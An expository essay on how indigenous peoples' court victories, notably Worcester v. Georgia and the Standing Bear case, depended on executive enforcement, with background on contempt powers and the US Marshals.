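# Court victories for indigenous peoples that depended on executive enforcement

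## How a court ruling is carried out, and who does it

Indigenous peoples have gone to court since the early nineteenth century to defend their land, their hunting and fishing, and their right to govern themselves, and they won several leading cases. The results varied widely. In the best-known case, *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not impose its laws on the Cherokee Nation. Georgia ignored the ruling, and within a few years federal troops drove the Cherokee west. Elsewhere, reluctant governments complied, sometimes after decades. Much of the difference depended on the executive, the branch of government that commands police, soldiers, prosecutors and agencies, such as a president, governor or cabinet.

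Courts depend on the executive by design. In *Federalist 78* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the draft US Constitution by arguing that the judiciary would be the least dangerous branch because the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse. Courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", he wrote, and need the executive's help even to give their judgments effect. Hamilton meant this to reassure readers, but it gives a litigant who has just beaten a government reason to worry, since that government may have to carry out the ruling.

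Courts depend on the executive to enforce their rulings, but this usually goes unnoticed because the losing party complies voluntarily. Enforcement is needed only in the rarer cases where the losing party refuses, and it requires people with powers that judges lack.

### One order, from decision to effect

A dispute in Colorado in the autumn of 2026 went through nearly every stage of enforcement in a month. The dispute did not involve tribes, but a federal court hearing a treaty case can use the same enforcement tools.

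Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, had held Ramon Quintero Alvarez since February. He petitioned for habeas corpus, a procedure that makes the jailer justify the detention. Judge Charlotte Sweeney ordered his release unless the government gave a reason to keep him. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Finds ICE in Contempt After Officers Rearrest Man Moments After Court-Ordered* (2026), government lawyers missed the 27 October deadline and ICE released him that day. He collected his belongings and walked through the lobby into a public area, where officers arrested him again.

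Sweeney could decide the case alone, but she relied on ICE to release people, and ICE still had officers waiting outside who could detain them again. She then called officials into court and questioned them. On 4 November Nichole Black, an assistant director of the ICE field office, testified that her superiors had told her to re-detain people with "some type of criminality", and that she thought letting them out briefly satisfied the release order. She knew of about ten such cases; *Judge blasts ICE over "ridiculous" justification for migrant arrest* (Rahman, 2026) reported that the count later rose to 18. On 9 November the office's acting director, Nathan Rasper, said that talks with colleagues in Minnesota had led him to believe the re-arrests could be lawful, and that after the first hearing he had told his officers to stop.

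On 18 November Sweeney held Black and the government respondents in contempt, which is a court's finding that someone disobeyed its order. Contempt can bring fines or jail, but KUNC's *ICE 'made a mockery of court orders' in Colorado, federal judge says* (2026) reported that Sweeney imposed neither because the government had cured the contempt by ending the practice. The government thus complied late, and the hearing seems to have prompted the change more than the contempt finding did. Rasper dated the change to two weeks before the finding, although the evidence for that date is his own sworn statement.

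### Contempt, and the officers behind it

If the re-arrests had continued, Sweeney could have gone further and used civil or criminal contempt. Civil contempt aims to make someone obey or to compensate the person harmed by the disobedience. A judge can fine an official by the day or jail the official until he or she complies. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a set fine or a fixed jail term. Justia's *The Contempt Power* quotes Justice Stephen Field, who called the power to punish contempt inherent in all courts, but an 1831 act limited the federal courts' use of it to a few kinds of misconduct, including disobeying a lawful order.

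Criminal contempt depends on the executive more than civil contempt does, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025). Criminal contempt needs a prosecutor unless the judge saw the offence in the courtroom, and the court must normally ask the government to supply one. If the government declines, the court must appoint another lawyer, which some critics say intrudes on executive power. The president can then pardon the offender. Civil contempt needs no prosecutor, and a pardon cannot undo it.

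Even in civil contempt, a judge depends on officers to make an arrest. These officers are the US Marshals, who guard federal courts and carry out their orders but belong to the Department of Justice. Their governing statute, in govinfo's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure*, makes it their primary mission to "obey, execute, and enforce" the orders of the federal district and appeals courts. It also lets the attorney general temporarily fill a vacant marshal's post. The president appoints and can dismiss the service's leaders, while ordinary deputies have some protection against dismissal without cause.

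This arrangement is less awkward when a federal court has ruled against a state, because the marshals then answer to a government other than the one that lost. Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, found that federal courts have fined state and local agencies for contempt in several important cases, with decisive effect, and have occasionally jailed state and local officials. When the federal executive loses, the marshals would have to act against their own branch of government. For *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), Parrillo searched thousands of opinions and docket sheets to see what happens in such cases. Litigants had begun contempt proceedings against federal agencies or officials about once a week in recent decades, and he identified some eighty suits in which a judge found contempt. Judges tried thirteen times to fine an agency, but higher courts consistently blocked the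 fines, sometimes within hours of the deadline. The only fines that stood were tiny ones that nobody appealed.

In the long litigation over money that the federal government held in trust for Native Americans and mismanaged, judges held officials of both the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations in contempt. According to NBC Philadelphia, those cases involved fines against the government and no threat of jail.

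Parrillo still thinks that a bare finding has force, because it shames officials among colleagues who expect them to obey courts. He also doubts that a president would lightly call off the marshals, and found no example in the literature of a president openly defying a court order since 1865. His evidence predates 2018. On 26 October 2026, Maureen Kelly, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, held Attorney General Todd Blanche, the homeland security secretary and a regional ICE director in civil contempt after immigration agents arrested a man whom a court had freed about two months earlier. She ordered them to pay his legal fees and costs, according to Aframnews' *Federal Judge Holds Trump Officials in Civil Contempt Over Unlawful Immigration Arrest*. The head of the Marshals Service reports to Blanche, so if Kelly had ordered jail instead, she would have been asking the marshals to arrest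 the head of their own department.

A judge must usually rely on an agency to learn whether it has obeyed a court order. In the Pennsylvania case, Boyle (2026), in *Pa. Judge Holds Feds In Civil Contempt In Immigration Case*, reported that the authorities repeatedly failed to comply with directives seeking information about the arrest, including an order to produce body-camera footage. One officer said that nobody had charged his camera's battery.

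Some scholars think courts are stronger than this suggests. Noll (2025), in *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive*, argues that judges can strip officials of legal immunity, fine them personally and impose professional penalties, all without an arrest, and that courts could appoint their own deputies if the marshals refused to act. Personal fines have been used at least once, in early 2026, when a Minnesota judge fined a government lawyer $500 for each day that a released detainee went without his documents, according to The New Republic's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven't Used Yet*. Court-appointed deputies are less plausible. Courts sometimes let other officers deliver criminal papers, but the U.S. Marshals Service's *Criminal Process* presents this as an option for when another officer can do it more easily. Sending a county sheriff past a security detail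 to seize a cabinet secretary would be much harder. The Supreme Court is expanding its own police, according to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court's security upgrade fits the world it helped make* (2026), but they are meant to replace the marshals in protecting the justices, which does not help a winning litigant get a ruling enforced.

### What the court orders

A litigant can seek contempt only if the court has issued the right kind of order. Disobeying an injunction, which tells a person or agency to do something or to stop, is contempt. A declaratory judgment states what the law is, for instance that a regulation is unlawful or that a tribe holds a certain right. An official who ignores one is not in contempt, and the winner has to go back and ask for an injunction. The Congressional Research Service groups vacatur, by which a court strikes down a regulation or policy, with declaratory judgments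 in this respect.

A court's declaration requires little of anyone on the day it is issued. Its effect comes later, and is strongest when the government needs the courts to get what it wants. A prosecutor seeking a conviction, for example, must appear before judges who will follow the ruling. A declaration is much less effective when the government can act without going to court, such as by sending in surveyors or bulldozers.

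A court can void a conviction and end a prosecution by itself, but it needs a jailer to release someone already in prison. In *Worcester*, Georgia had imprisoned missionaries for living on Cherokee land without a state permit. The Supreme Court sent the Georgia trial court a mandate, a formal order to carry out the higher court's judgment. The mandate, reproduced in DocsTeach's *Supreme Court Mandate to Carry the Judgment into Execution*, annulled the sentence and ended all proceedings. It could not itself free the missionaries, because the penitentiary belonged to Georgia.

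Injunctions need the most help, for the longest time, when they require a government to act rather than to refrain from acting, because someone has to check month after month whether the agency is doing the work. Parrillo found that compliance problems are most common with these orders, and that judges often grant repeated extensions because they cannot tell whether an agency's excuses about money and staff are true.

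A single payment discharges a money judgment against the United States, but a court cannot make that payment itself, because the Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it. Damages are also generally unavailable in suits that challenge the legality of a federal policy, and a people that sued to keep a place may not want money instead.

### Treaties, and the two governments

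In US law, a treaty with a tribe is an agreement between governments. The Constitution makes treaties, like federal statutes, part of the supreme law of the land, so they override conflicting state laws. Congress stopped new treaties with tribes in 1871 but left existing ones in force. Many of these contain treaty rights, which are what a people kept for itself, or was promised by the United States, when it gave up land. A common example is the right to keep fishing at traditional sites.

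States often have to accept promises that the federal government made to tribes, even when the fish, land and tax revenue at stake are inside the state and its voters want them. This can put the two governments on opposite sides of a lawsuit. On paper, Georgia and the federal government were already at odds in the Cherokee dispute. Georgia prosecuted missionaries for living on Cherokee land without a state permit, although both the Cherokee Nation and the federal government had given them permission to live there.

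However, a tribe cannot count on federal support, as federal lawyers may argue for it in one case and against it in the next. The United States is also the party bound by the treaty promise, and its courts have held that Congress has a "plenary power" to override tribal treaties by ordinary statute.

### Four ways to lose after winning

A ruling fails most plainly when the losing party disobeys it and nobody compels it to comply. Georgia did not release the missionaries when the mandate came, and President Andrew Jackson did not intervene. Federal executives have also disobeyed court rulings. In 1861, soldiers refused Chief Justice Roger Taney's order to release a prisoner named John Merryman, and President Abraham Lincoln disregarded the ruling.

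A government may obey a court order only for the people it names and treat everyone else as before. Federal agencies have a settled practice, called nonacquiescence, of honouring the judgment in a case they lost but declining to adopt the court's reading of the law in cases where no order binds them. Parrillo notes that the practice has a substantial claim to legitimacy, so an agency can follow it without risking contempt. Everyone else affected must then sue separately. According to a Reuters analysis cited by The New Republic, federal judges had found some 4,400 times that the Trump administration had detained immigrants unlawfully, while its lawyers went on making the same arguments. For a tribe, the equivalent is officials declining to apply a ruling about one fisherman or one parcel of land to the next.

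A legislature can also undo a court victory by changing the law, without anyone disobeying the ruling. If Congress dislikes a court's reading of a statute, it can rewrite the statute or limit the power of the federal courts to hear such disputes. Everyone who wins under a statute runs this risk. Tribes also run it when they win under a treaty, because Congress's plenary power over Indian affairs allows it to override treaties.

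Finally, a right may go undisputed while nobody funds or enforces it. A fishing right is worth little if neighbours cut the nets and no officer comes, and a judge has no budget to hire one. The same thing happens in more routine cases. Parrillo describes a suit to make the federal health department give Medicare recipients clearer notice when it refused them benefits. The judge, Jack Weinstein, spent six years modifying and clarifying his orders before the department complied.

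## 1828 to 1838: Worcester v. Georgia and the removal of the Cherokee

In the 1820s the Cherokee Nation held land in northern Georgia and neighbouring parts of Tennessee, North Carolina and Alabama under treaties with the United States. In one of these, the 1791 Treaty of Holston, the federal government guaranteed the Cherokee all the land they had not ceded. But in an 1802 compact it also promised Georgia that it would extinguish Indian title inside the state, in return for Georgia's western lands. By 1824 Georgia was complaining about the delay.

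The Cherokee did not want to sell their land, and their council of chiefs had told President James Monroe's commissioners that it would never again cede "one foot more of our land". The Cherokee farmed, ran a printing press, and in 1827 adopted a constitution that resembled the American one. In *The Cherokee Indians and the Supreme Court*, an essay written while he was a Supreme Court justice, Breyer (2000) puts their number in northern Georgia at about 13,500, including 1,277 Black people they held as slaves.

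### Georgia extends its laws

The new constitution infuriated Georgia's legislature, which passed a series of laws in response. Chief Justice John Marshall, in *Opinion of the Supreme Court of the United States*, dated the first to December 1828. According to New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia*, the state annexed the Cherokee lands, abolished the Cherokee government and courts, and set up a process for giving the land to white citizens. Prospectors found gold there in 1829, and Georgians moved in to mine it. Further laws forbade the Cherokee to dig for gold on their own land and ordered the arrest of any Cherokee who persuaded others not to emigrate.

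The federal executive had the means to keep intruders out. Federal law prohibited anyone from settling or trading on Indian land without a licence, and federal troops were already in the gold fields. Georgia's governor asked Andrew Jackson, who had become president in 1829, to withdraw them. *For Their Own Good*, the New Republic version of Breyer's essay, recounts that Jackson withdrew the troops and announced that a state could extend its laws over Indian land within its borders regardless of treaties. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. The act let the president offer tribes western land in exchange for their own, but it gave Georgia no right to take Cherokee land without a treaty.

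### Corn Tassel and the first lawsuit

In 1830 a Georgia court convicted a Cherokee man known as Corn Tassel of murdering another Cherokee on Cherokee land, a crime that the Cherokee had the right to try under the treaties. William Wirt, a former US attorney general whom the Cherokee had hired, took the case to the Supreme Court. The Court sent the Georgia judge a writ of error, which tells a lower court to send up its record for review. The judge gave the writ to Governor George Gilmer, who sent it to the legislature with a message that he would disregard any such order and use force to resist its enforcement. The legislators resolved to take no part in the appeal and authorised the execution. Georgia hanged Tassel two days later, in December.

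Only Georgia officials could have stopped the hanging. *The Cherokee Cases* (Berutti, 1992) reports that the Cherokee had asked Jackson to uphold their treaty rights in the case and that he refused.

Wirt concluded that he could not rely on Georgia's courts. He considered suing federal officials for an order that would make them honour the treaties, by force if necessary, but that would have drawn the president or his cabinet directly into the case and invited the justices to call the matter a political question beyond their power. He also considered trespass suits against individual settlers, but Georgia's courts, or federal courts sitting in Georgia, would have heard them. In the end he sued Georgia itself in the Supreme Court, which under the Constitution can hear disputes between a state and a foreign state without a lower court deciding first. In the complaint, as U.S. Reports records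 it, the Cherokee called themselves "a foreign state, not owing allegiance to the United States".

Wirt asked for an injunction to stop Georgia from enforcing its laws anywhere in Cherokee territory. Of all the orders the Cherokee sought in these years, this one came closest to protecting their land. Wirt knew the justices would wonder who would carry it out, so he raised the question himself. He asked whether the Court was "to anticipate that the President will not do his duty", and told the justices to do their own duty and trust public opinion to make others do theirs.

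On 18 March 1831 the Court dismissed the suit, *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia*. Marshall held that the Court had no jurisdiction because the Cherokee were not a foreign state under the Constitution but a "domestic dependent nation", whose relation to the United States resembled that of a ward to a guardian. He added that controlling Georgia's legislature and restraining its physical force, as the Cherokee asked, might be too political a task for a court, but he did not decide the point.

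The justices were more sympathetic to the Cherokee than the result suggests. According to Berutti, the vote was four to two. Marshall wrote for himself and one colleague, two others agreed with the result on grounds much harsher to the Cherokee, and two dissented. Breyer gives the vote as seven to two, but the Court then had only seven members. Marshall wrote that a majority of the judges accepted that the Cherokee were "a distinct political society" capable of governing itself, in a passage reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 3 (Indians)*. He also hinted that the Court might rule on their right to the land in a proper case with proper parties.

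Berutti thinks the Court dismissed the case to protect itself, because a House bill would have taken away its power to review state rulings. But the House had voted the bill down in January, so the threat had eased by the time the Court ruled. Marshall's remark about restraining Georgia's physical force is better evidence that he was thinking about enforcement.

### Two prisoners who would not take a pardon

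The proper case came out of another of Georgia's new laws. It required white people living in the Cherokee Nation to get a licence from the state and swear to support its laws, and it gave them until 1 March 1831. Its targets were New England missionaries who were encouraging the Cherokee to stay. One was Samuel Worcester, a minister from Vermont who translated the Bible into Cherokee with Elias Boudinot, editor of the *Cherokee Phoenix* newspaper. Another was Elizur Butler, a missionary and physician. (Boudinot sometimes appears in teaching materials as Worcester's fellow prisoner, but that was Butler.)

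Georgia arrested Worcester, Butler and several others that March. A Georgia judge released Worcester because, as postmaster at New Echota, the Cherokee capital, he was there on federal authority. Gilmer then persuaded the federal government to dismiss him as postmaster, and in July the Georgia Guard arrested him again. Jackson's administration had thus helped the prosecution months before there was a ruling to enforce. In September a jury in Gwinnett County convicted eleven men, and the court sentenced them to four years' hard labour. The governor offered to pardon anyone who would take the oath, and nine accepted. Worcester and Butler refused, which gave Wirt a case that the Supreme Court clearly had the power to hear and clients whom Georgia was unlikely to execute.

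The Court heard the argument over several days in February 1832. Georgia sent no lawyer, although the clerk of the Gwinnett court sent the trial record to Washington. On 3 March Marshall gave judgment for Worcester. He reasoned that European powers, and the United States after them, had always dealt with Indian nations by treaty, and that making a treaty with a people implies that it can govern itself. The Cherokee had accepted American protection, but Marshall held that a weak state may place itself under the protection of a stronger one "without stripping itself of the right of government". The Cherokee Nation was therefore a distinct community with its own territory, in which "the laws of Georgia can have no force". Georgians could enter only with Cherokee consent or in conformity with treaties and acts of Congress, and only the federal government could deal with the Nation.

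The decision was not unanimous, although Breyer says it was. Baldwin questioned whether the Court had a valid record, since only the clerk had certified it and not the judge. A Georgia newspaper printed his separate opinion, *The Cherokee Case*, that spring. Some accounts put five justices on Worcester's side and others, including Berutti's, put six, apparently because they differ on whether Justice William Johnson took part.

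### An order addressed to one county court

Although Marshall's reasoning applied to the whole Cherokee territory, his order covered only the two prisoners, and the Court sent a mandate for each to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County. The mandates did not give orders to Georgia's governor or address the gold mines, surveyors or settlers, which were not at issue in an appeal from a criminal conviction.

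The mandates also did not go to the keeper of the state penitentiary, who was holding the two men. Either the Gwinnett judge or the governor had to order him to release them.

The justices sent the case back to Georgia because section 25 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 left them little choice. It allowed the Supreme Court to review a state court's final judgment if that court had upheld a state law challenged as contrary to a federal treaty or statute. When the justices reversed such a judgment, they had to return the case to the state court for execution. They could order execution themselves only if they had already returned the case once and the state court had failed to act.

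Georgia used that chance to delay. On 17 March the prisoners' lawyers asked the Gwinnett court to accept the mandate and release their clients. The court refused, and it would not record anything, including its refusal. Sundquist (2010), in *Worcester V. Georgia*, thinks this was deliberate, because without a written ruling it was harder for the Supreme Court to issue a further order. The court did let the lawyers swear an affidavit about what had happened. They then went to the new governor, Wilson Lumpkin, who told them "you shall not get 'round me" and also refused to put anything in writing.

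The lawyers could now ask the Supreme Court for the second, stronger order, but the justices had finished their term and would not sit again until January 1833. Federal judges could not use habeas corpus in the meantime, because the 1789 act limited it to prisoners in federal custody. Worcester and Butler therefore stayed in the penitentiary for ten months, during which no court order directed a marshal or any other federal officer to act. Neither Jackson nor the federal government was a party to the case.

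### South Carolina changes the president's interest

On 6 November 1832 Lumpkin was still promising the legislature that he would meet the Court's "usurpation" with determined resistance. On 24 November South Carolina adopted an ordinance of nullification, in which it claimed the power to void the federal tariff on imports within its borders. It also forbade anyone to appeal its decisions to the Supreme Court, or even to copy the court records needed for an appeal.

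Jackson had tolerated much the same behaviour from Georgia, but the tariff funded the federal government, and he would not let a state refuse to collect it. In December he issued a proclamation that called a state's claim to annul federal law incompatible with the existence of the Union. His critics saw the inconsistency at once, and one newspaper wrote that only a supporter of Jackson or of his running mate, Martin Van Buren, could see any essential difference between the two states' conduct. If Georgia took South Carolina's side, Jackson would face two defiant states. Worcester and Butler were also planning to return to the Supreme Court in January, and a second order from the Court would have forced him either to enforce federal law against Georgia as well or to explain why he would not.

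The administration therefore wanted the two men out of prison before the Court met. Secretary of War Lewis Cass, Senator John Forsyth of Georgia and Van Buren's allies lobbied Lumpkin for a pardon. The encyclopedia entry *Cherokee Indian Cases* says Jackson convinced the governor that freeing Worcester was the way to dissociate Georgia from nullification. On 22 December Georgia repealed the law under which it had convicted the missionaries. The New Georgia Encyclopedia gives more weight to public criticism of the imprisonment. That criticism must have mattered, but it had gone on for more than a year, and Lumpkin gave way within weeks of South Carolina's ordinance.

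The missionaries were reluctant to give up their case. Worcester had asked who would rely on the Supreme Court again if he and Butler gave in because they feared its decision would not be enforced. But his mission board now advised him to accept release, since the ruling had already established his right to be free and he could gain little by staying in prison. Friends of the Union also warned that more litigation might lead Georgia to side with South Carolina. On 8 January 1833 Worcester told Wirt to stop all proceedings and wrote to Lumpkin, adding that he had not changed his mind about the principles. Lumpkin took the letter as an insult. Worcester apologised in a second letter that left the matter to "the magnanimity of the State", and on 14 January Lumpkin ordered the release. Two days later Jackson asked Congress for military powers to use against South Carolina.

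In a lecture quoted in Turtle Talk's *Justice Breyer and "The Yale Lectures"*, Breyer says the Court's order was "ultimately enforced", then asks whether it really was. For the missionaries, I would call the outcome a settlement. Georgia released two prisoners, admitted nothing about its power over Cherokee country, and ended the lawsuit that might have produced a stronger order.

### The land

Georgia kept distributing Cherokee land throughout the dispute. In the autumn of 1832, while Worcester and Butler were still in prison, the state began a public lottery for the territory where Marshall had said its laws had no force. It divided most of the country into lots of 160 acres and the gold district into lots of 40, and white Georgians drew for them. Settlers with Georgia titles then moved onto farms where Cherokee families were living, and this continued after the missionaries were released.

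Tennessee's highest court also declined to follow *Worcester*. In *State v. Foreman* (1835), it allowed the state to apply its criminal law in Indian territory. A state that prosecuted a Cherokee could therefore expect its own courts to side with it, and the defendant would have to go through the same long appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court that Worcester had.

The federal government, meanwhile, pressed for a removal treaty. Most Cherokee, led by their principal chief, John Ross, refused to negotiate one. A minority, including Boudinot, had come to think that removal was unavoidable and that the Nation should get the best terms it could. On 29 December 1835, members of this group signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all the Cherokee land in the east for $5 million. The signers were Cherokee but had no authority from the Cherokee government. Berutti is mistaken in writing that no member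 of the Nation signed. According to The New Republic, between 300 and 500 people attended the treaty meeting, out of a population of more than 17,000. Sundquist writes that at most 114 voted for the treaty.

Ross called the treaty a forgery and brought the Senate a petition against it with about sixteen thousand signatures. The Senate ratified it anyway, by one vote. General John Wool, who commanded the federal troops in Cherokee country, reported that almost all Cherokee opposed the treaty, and that many were living on roots and sap because they feared that accepting government rations would look like consent. Jackson replied that he no longer recognised any Cherokee government. He ordered Wool to enforce the treaty and forbade the Cherokee to assemble to discuss it. Lumpkin, who had kept the missionaries in prison, became one of the commissioners who carried out the treaty.

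In 1838, under President Van Buren, the US Army rounded up almost all the remaining Cherokee and sent them west on the Trail of Tears to what is now Oklahoma. Nobody kept a full count of the dead. The most commonly cited estimate, about 4,000, comes from Elizur Butler, who travelled with one of the parties as a physician. Other estimates range from about 2,000 to 8,000, a figure the demographer Russell Thornton thought possible. The range is wide partly because records of the march omit many who died in the holding camps beforehand or of disease soon after arriving.

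### Whether Jackson defied the Court

Many people know the case through a remark that Jackson probably never made, "John Marshall has made his decision; now let him enforce it." The remark is still a fair guide to his mood. The newspaper editor Horace Greeley published it in 1864, nearly twenty years after Jackson's death, and gave a former Massachusetts congressman as his source. No record of it from 1832 has turned up. In April of that year, however, Jackson wrote to his friend John Coffee that the decision "has fell still born" and that the Court could not make Georgia yield. The historian Edwin Miles collected other reports of his attitude. In March 1832, newspapers wrote that Jackson would not help if the Court asked him to, and a Virginia politician described him joking in private that he might call out the Massachusetts militia to enforce the ruling.

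Whether Jackson defied the Court is a separate question, because defiance requires an order. Vladeck (2025), in *What Really Happened in Worcester v. Georgia?*, argues that the case cannot be an example of a president defying the Supreme Court, because it concerned the validity of a Georgia criminal law and the federal government was not a party. The historians Stuart Banner and Jill Norgren also conclude that Jackson had nothing to enforce. The procedural history supports them. When Jackson wrote to Coffee, only Georgia officials had disobeyed an order, and the Court could not issue a further order until the following January. The missionaries dropped the case before the Court sat again.

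DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site, nevertheless attributes the ruling's failure to the executive branch's not enforcing it. Sundquist makes the fullest argument for blaming Jackson. The Constitution requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and treaties are law. The Court, in an opinion by Marshall, had confirmed that the Cherokee treaties were valid and that the United States had pledged in them to keep its citizens off Cherokee land. Jackson did not need a court order to honour that pledge, and his response to South Carolina showed he was willing to threaten force against a state when he cared about the law it was breaking.

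This argument is persuasive about the treaties but weaker about the judgment. Jackson's treaty duty to the Cherokee did not depend on *Worcester*, and he had already broken it when he withdrew the troops from the gold fields, more than a year before Marshall ruled. But neglecting a treaty is different from receiving a court's command and refusing it. A court can, at least in principle, hold a president in contempt for the refusal, whereas in the 1830s nobody had found a way to make a president keep a treaty.

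The justices may bear some of the responsibility. Berutti argues that they knew Jackson would probably not act, so they skipped the usual step of preparing an order for federal marshals to avoid a public refusal and preserve the precedent. That motive is plausible, since Justice Joseph Story wrote to his wife just after the decision that Georgia would probably resist and that he did not believe the president would interfere. But Berutti seems to be wrong about the usual step, because the 1789 act required the Court to give the state court a chance to comply first. That requirement is enough to explain the justices' restraint in March 1832 without a political motive.

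Sundquist thinks the Court could still have done more by having a marshal deliver the mandate to the Gwinnett court, issuing a second order when Georgia ignored the first, and, in later years, ordering settlers off Cherokee land. A marshal would have made the delivery more imposing but could not have made the judge sign anything. A second order was a real possibility until the missionaries settled. To expel settlers, the Court would have needed a new case, and nobody brought one.

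Sundquist contrasts the Court's conduct with *Cooper v. Aaron*, the 1958 decision in which the justices told Arkansas officials that they could not nullify the desegregation of schools in Little Rock. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because President Dwight Eisenhower had sent paratroopers to Little Rock in 1957, a year before the Court issued that opinion. The justices therefore already had the executive's support, which Marshall lacked.

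*Worcester* remained a precedent, although this did not help the people who had brought the case. The Court revived Marshall's account of tribal sovereignty in the later twentieth century, and tribes have since used the decision against states with considerable success, but later rulings have narrowed it.

### What protecting the land would have required

If Georgia had released the missionaries in March 1832, as the Court ordered, the state would have lost the power to imprison white people for living among the Cherokee without a licence, but its surveyors could have kept working. To stop them, the Cherokee needed an order against the officials running the survey and the lottery, or against the settlers.

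After *Cherokee Nation*, the Cherokee could not get such an order by suing Georgia directly in the Supreme Court. They could have sued settlers one by one for trespass, as Wirt had once considered, but each suit would have covered only one of thousands of lots. Most would have started in Georgia's courts, before judges and juries who stood to gain from the lottery. The Cherokee would have had to appeal each loss to the Supreme Court, and any case they won there would have gone back to the court that had ruled against them.

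A broad injunction would have avoided that problem but created a worse one, because someone would have had to guard a large territory against an armed state for years. Thomas Foster, a Georgia congressman, told the House that neither the Court nor the president could raise a posse big enough to carry out even the *Worcester* judgment. He was boasting, but Georgia had backed up similar boasts before. In the 1820s it set out to survey the land of the Creek, the Cherokee's neighbours to the south. President John Quincy Adams, who unlike Jackson took the tribe's side, sent a general to stop the survey. Governor George Troup put the militia on alert and refused to let the Supreme Court settle the dispute. The confrontation ended when the federal government bought the land from the Creek, which gave Georgia what it wanted.

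Only troops could do the task, and the president commanded them. The trade and intercourse act of 1802 allowed him to use soldiers to remove intruders from Indian land, but it left the decision to him. A court could hardly have ordered him to decide a particular way, and Wirt had avoided asking for such an order.

An injunction against Georgia would not have bound the United States, even if Georgia had obeyed it. Marshall had ruled that only the federal government could deal with the Cherokee, and the federal government made the Treaty of New Echota and sent the army to carry it out. To keep their land after 1835, the Cherokee would have needed a second ruling declaring the treaty void because its signers had no right to sell the land. Jackson or Van Buren would then have had to comply by withdrawing the army.

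## From 1879: federal rulings kept narrow, left unfunded or paid in money

In the century and a half after the Cherokee removal, federal officials could usually limit a ruling's effect without ignoring it. The army could free the people named in an order and keep holding their relatives. The government could leave a tribe without the means to use its water right while building canals for its neighbours, and Congress could take land by statute and pay for it a hundred years later.

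### Standing Bear and Big Snake

The Ponca farmed along the Niobrara River, in what is now northern Nebraska. In an 1858 treaty they gave up most of their land, and the United States promised to protect them on the rest. Judge Dundy, who later heard their case in federal court, recounted how they lost that land in *United States ex rel. Standing Bear v. Crook*. In 1868 the government included the Ponca reservation in land it assigned to the Sioux, without consulting the Ponca. In 1876 Congress provided $25,000 to move them to the Indian Territory, now Oklahoma, if the tribe consented. A chief named Standing Bear protested, but troops enforced the removal. He later testified that 158 of the 581 people who went had died within a year or so.

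Standing Bear's sixteen-year-old son died in the Indian Territory in December 1878, after asking to be buried at home. According to the National Park Service, Standing Bear set out within weeks with the boy's bones and a small group, mostly women and children. They walked north through the winter and reached the Omaha reservation about two months later. The army arrested them for leaving the Indian Territory without permission. General George Crook, who had to carry out the order, disliked it and asked an Omaha newspaperman, Thomas Tibbles, for help. Tibbles found two lawyers, who petitioned for habeas corpus for Standing Bear and 25 others.

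The US attorney argued that an Indian was not a "person" who could ask for a writ of habeas corpus. On 12 May 1879 Judge Elmer Dundy ruled that an Indian was a person, and people still remember the case for that ruling. The rest of his opinion was a greater threat to the government. A statute let the army remove trespassers from a reservation but required soldiers to hand them over to the civil authorities. Dundy found no law that let officials move Indians from one part of the country to another against their will in peacetime. He ordered the Ponca released, and Crook let them go.

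Dundy's order covered only the 26 petitioners, who had told the court that they had left their tribe for good, but his reasoning was much broader. He wrote that he had found no authority to remove by force "any Indians, whether belonging to a tribe or not". By that reasoning, the several hundred Ponca still in the Indian Territory could have gone home too, as could many other peoples whom the army was holding on reservations. Nebraska Studies' *The Decision* describes eastern newspapers worrying about this prospect, and the *Cincinnati Gazette* denounced the ruling as impertinence.

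Even the people Dundy freed had almost nowhere to live. He had upheld the Commissioner of Indian Affairs' power to expel outsiders from reservations, including the Omaha land where Crook had arrested them. Their old reservation still legally belonged to the Sioux. *Chief Standing Bear and the Declaration of Independence* (Bristow, 2025) points out that the suit had not asked for the land back.

Three days after the ruling, the Omaha Herald's *A Perturbance in the Indian Ring* mocked the "sudden alarm" at the Indian Bureau, where Commissioner Ezra Hayt wanted an appeal. According to a note printed with Dundy's opinion, Justice Samuel Miller refused to hear the appeal because the Ponca were not present. Crook had already released them, and nobody had taken security for their return. The National Park Service says that the Supreme Court refused the case, but Miller was probably acting alone,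 as the justice assigned to that circuit. In a re-enactment script on the same Park Service page, the interior secretary, Carl Schurz, stops the appeal because he fears he would lose. No higher court confirmed Dundy's reasoning, so officials outside Nebraska could treat it as one judge's opinion.

Standing Bear's brother, Big Snake, tested the ruling that same month by leading about thirty Ponca from their reservation in the Indian Territory to the Cheyenne one, roughly a hundred miles away. General William Sherman, who commanded the army, had them sent back and wrote that the release in Nebraska did not apply to anyone else. Sherman read the order correctly, although LitCharts' *Bury My Heart at Wounded Knee*, a study guide to Dee Brown's history of the Indian wars, treats the ruling as having freed all the Ponca and Sherman's reading as lopsided. Big Snake needed a writ of his own, but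 the federal court responsible for the Indian Territory sat at Fort Smith, Arkansas, well over a hundred miles from the Ponca agency, and he had no one like Tibbles to find him a lawyer.

On 31 October 1879 soldiers came to arrest Big Snake in the agency office, after the government's agent, William Whiteman, complained that Big Snake had threatened him. A Ponca witness, Hairy Bear, later said that Big Snake had no weapon, asked what he had done and refused to go. The soldiers struck him with their rifles, and one shot him dead. The Interior Department called the shooting an accident. *Standing Bear Becomes a Person 1879* (2018), a reposted chapter of Brown's book, says that an inquiry into the killing had no result, and that officials told other Ponca that only Washington could let them return north.

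The government knew it had wronged the tribe. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs conceded in a report that the Ponca had never forfeited the treaty pledge of protection, and his department had sent Congress a relief bill in February 1879, before Standing Bear reached the Omaha reservation. Two years later, after Standing Bear had toured eastern cities telling the story, Congress voted $165,000 for the Ponca and let his group settle on the Niobrara. Most of the tribe stayed in the Indian Territory.

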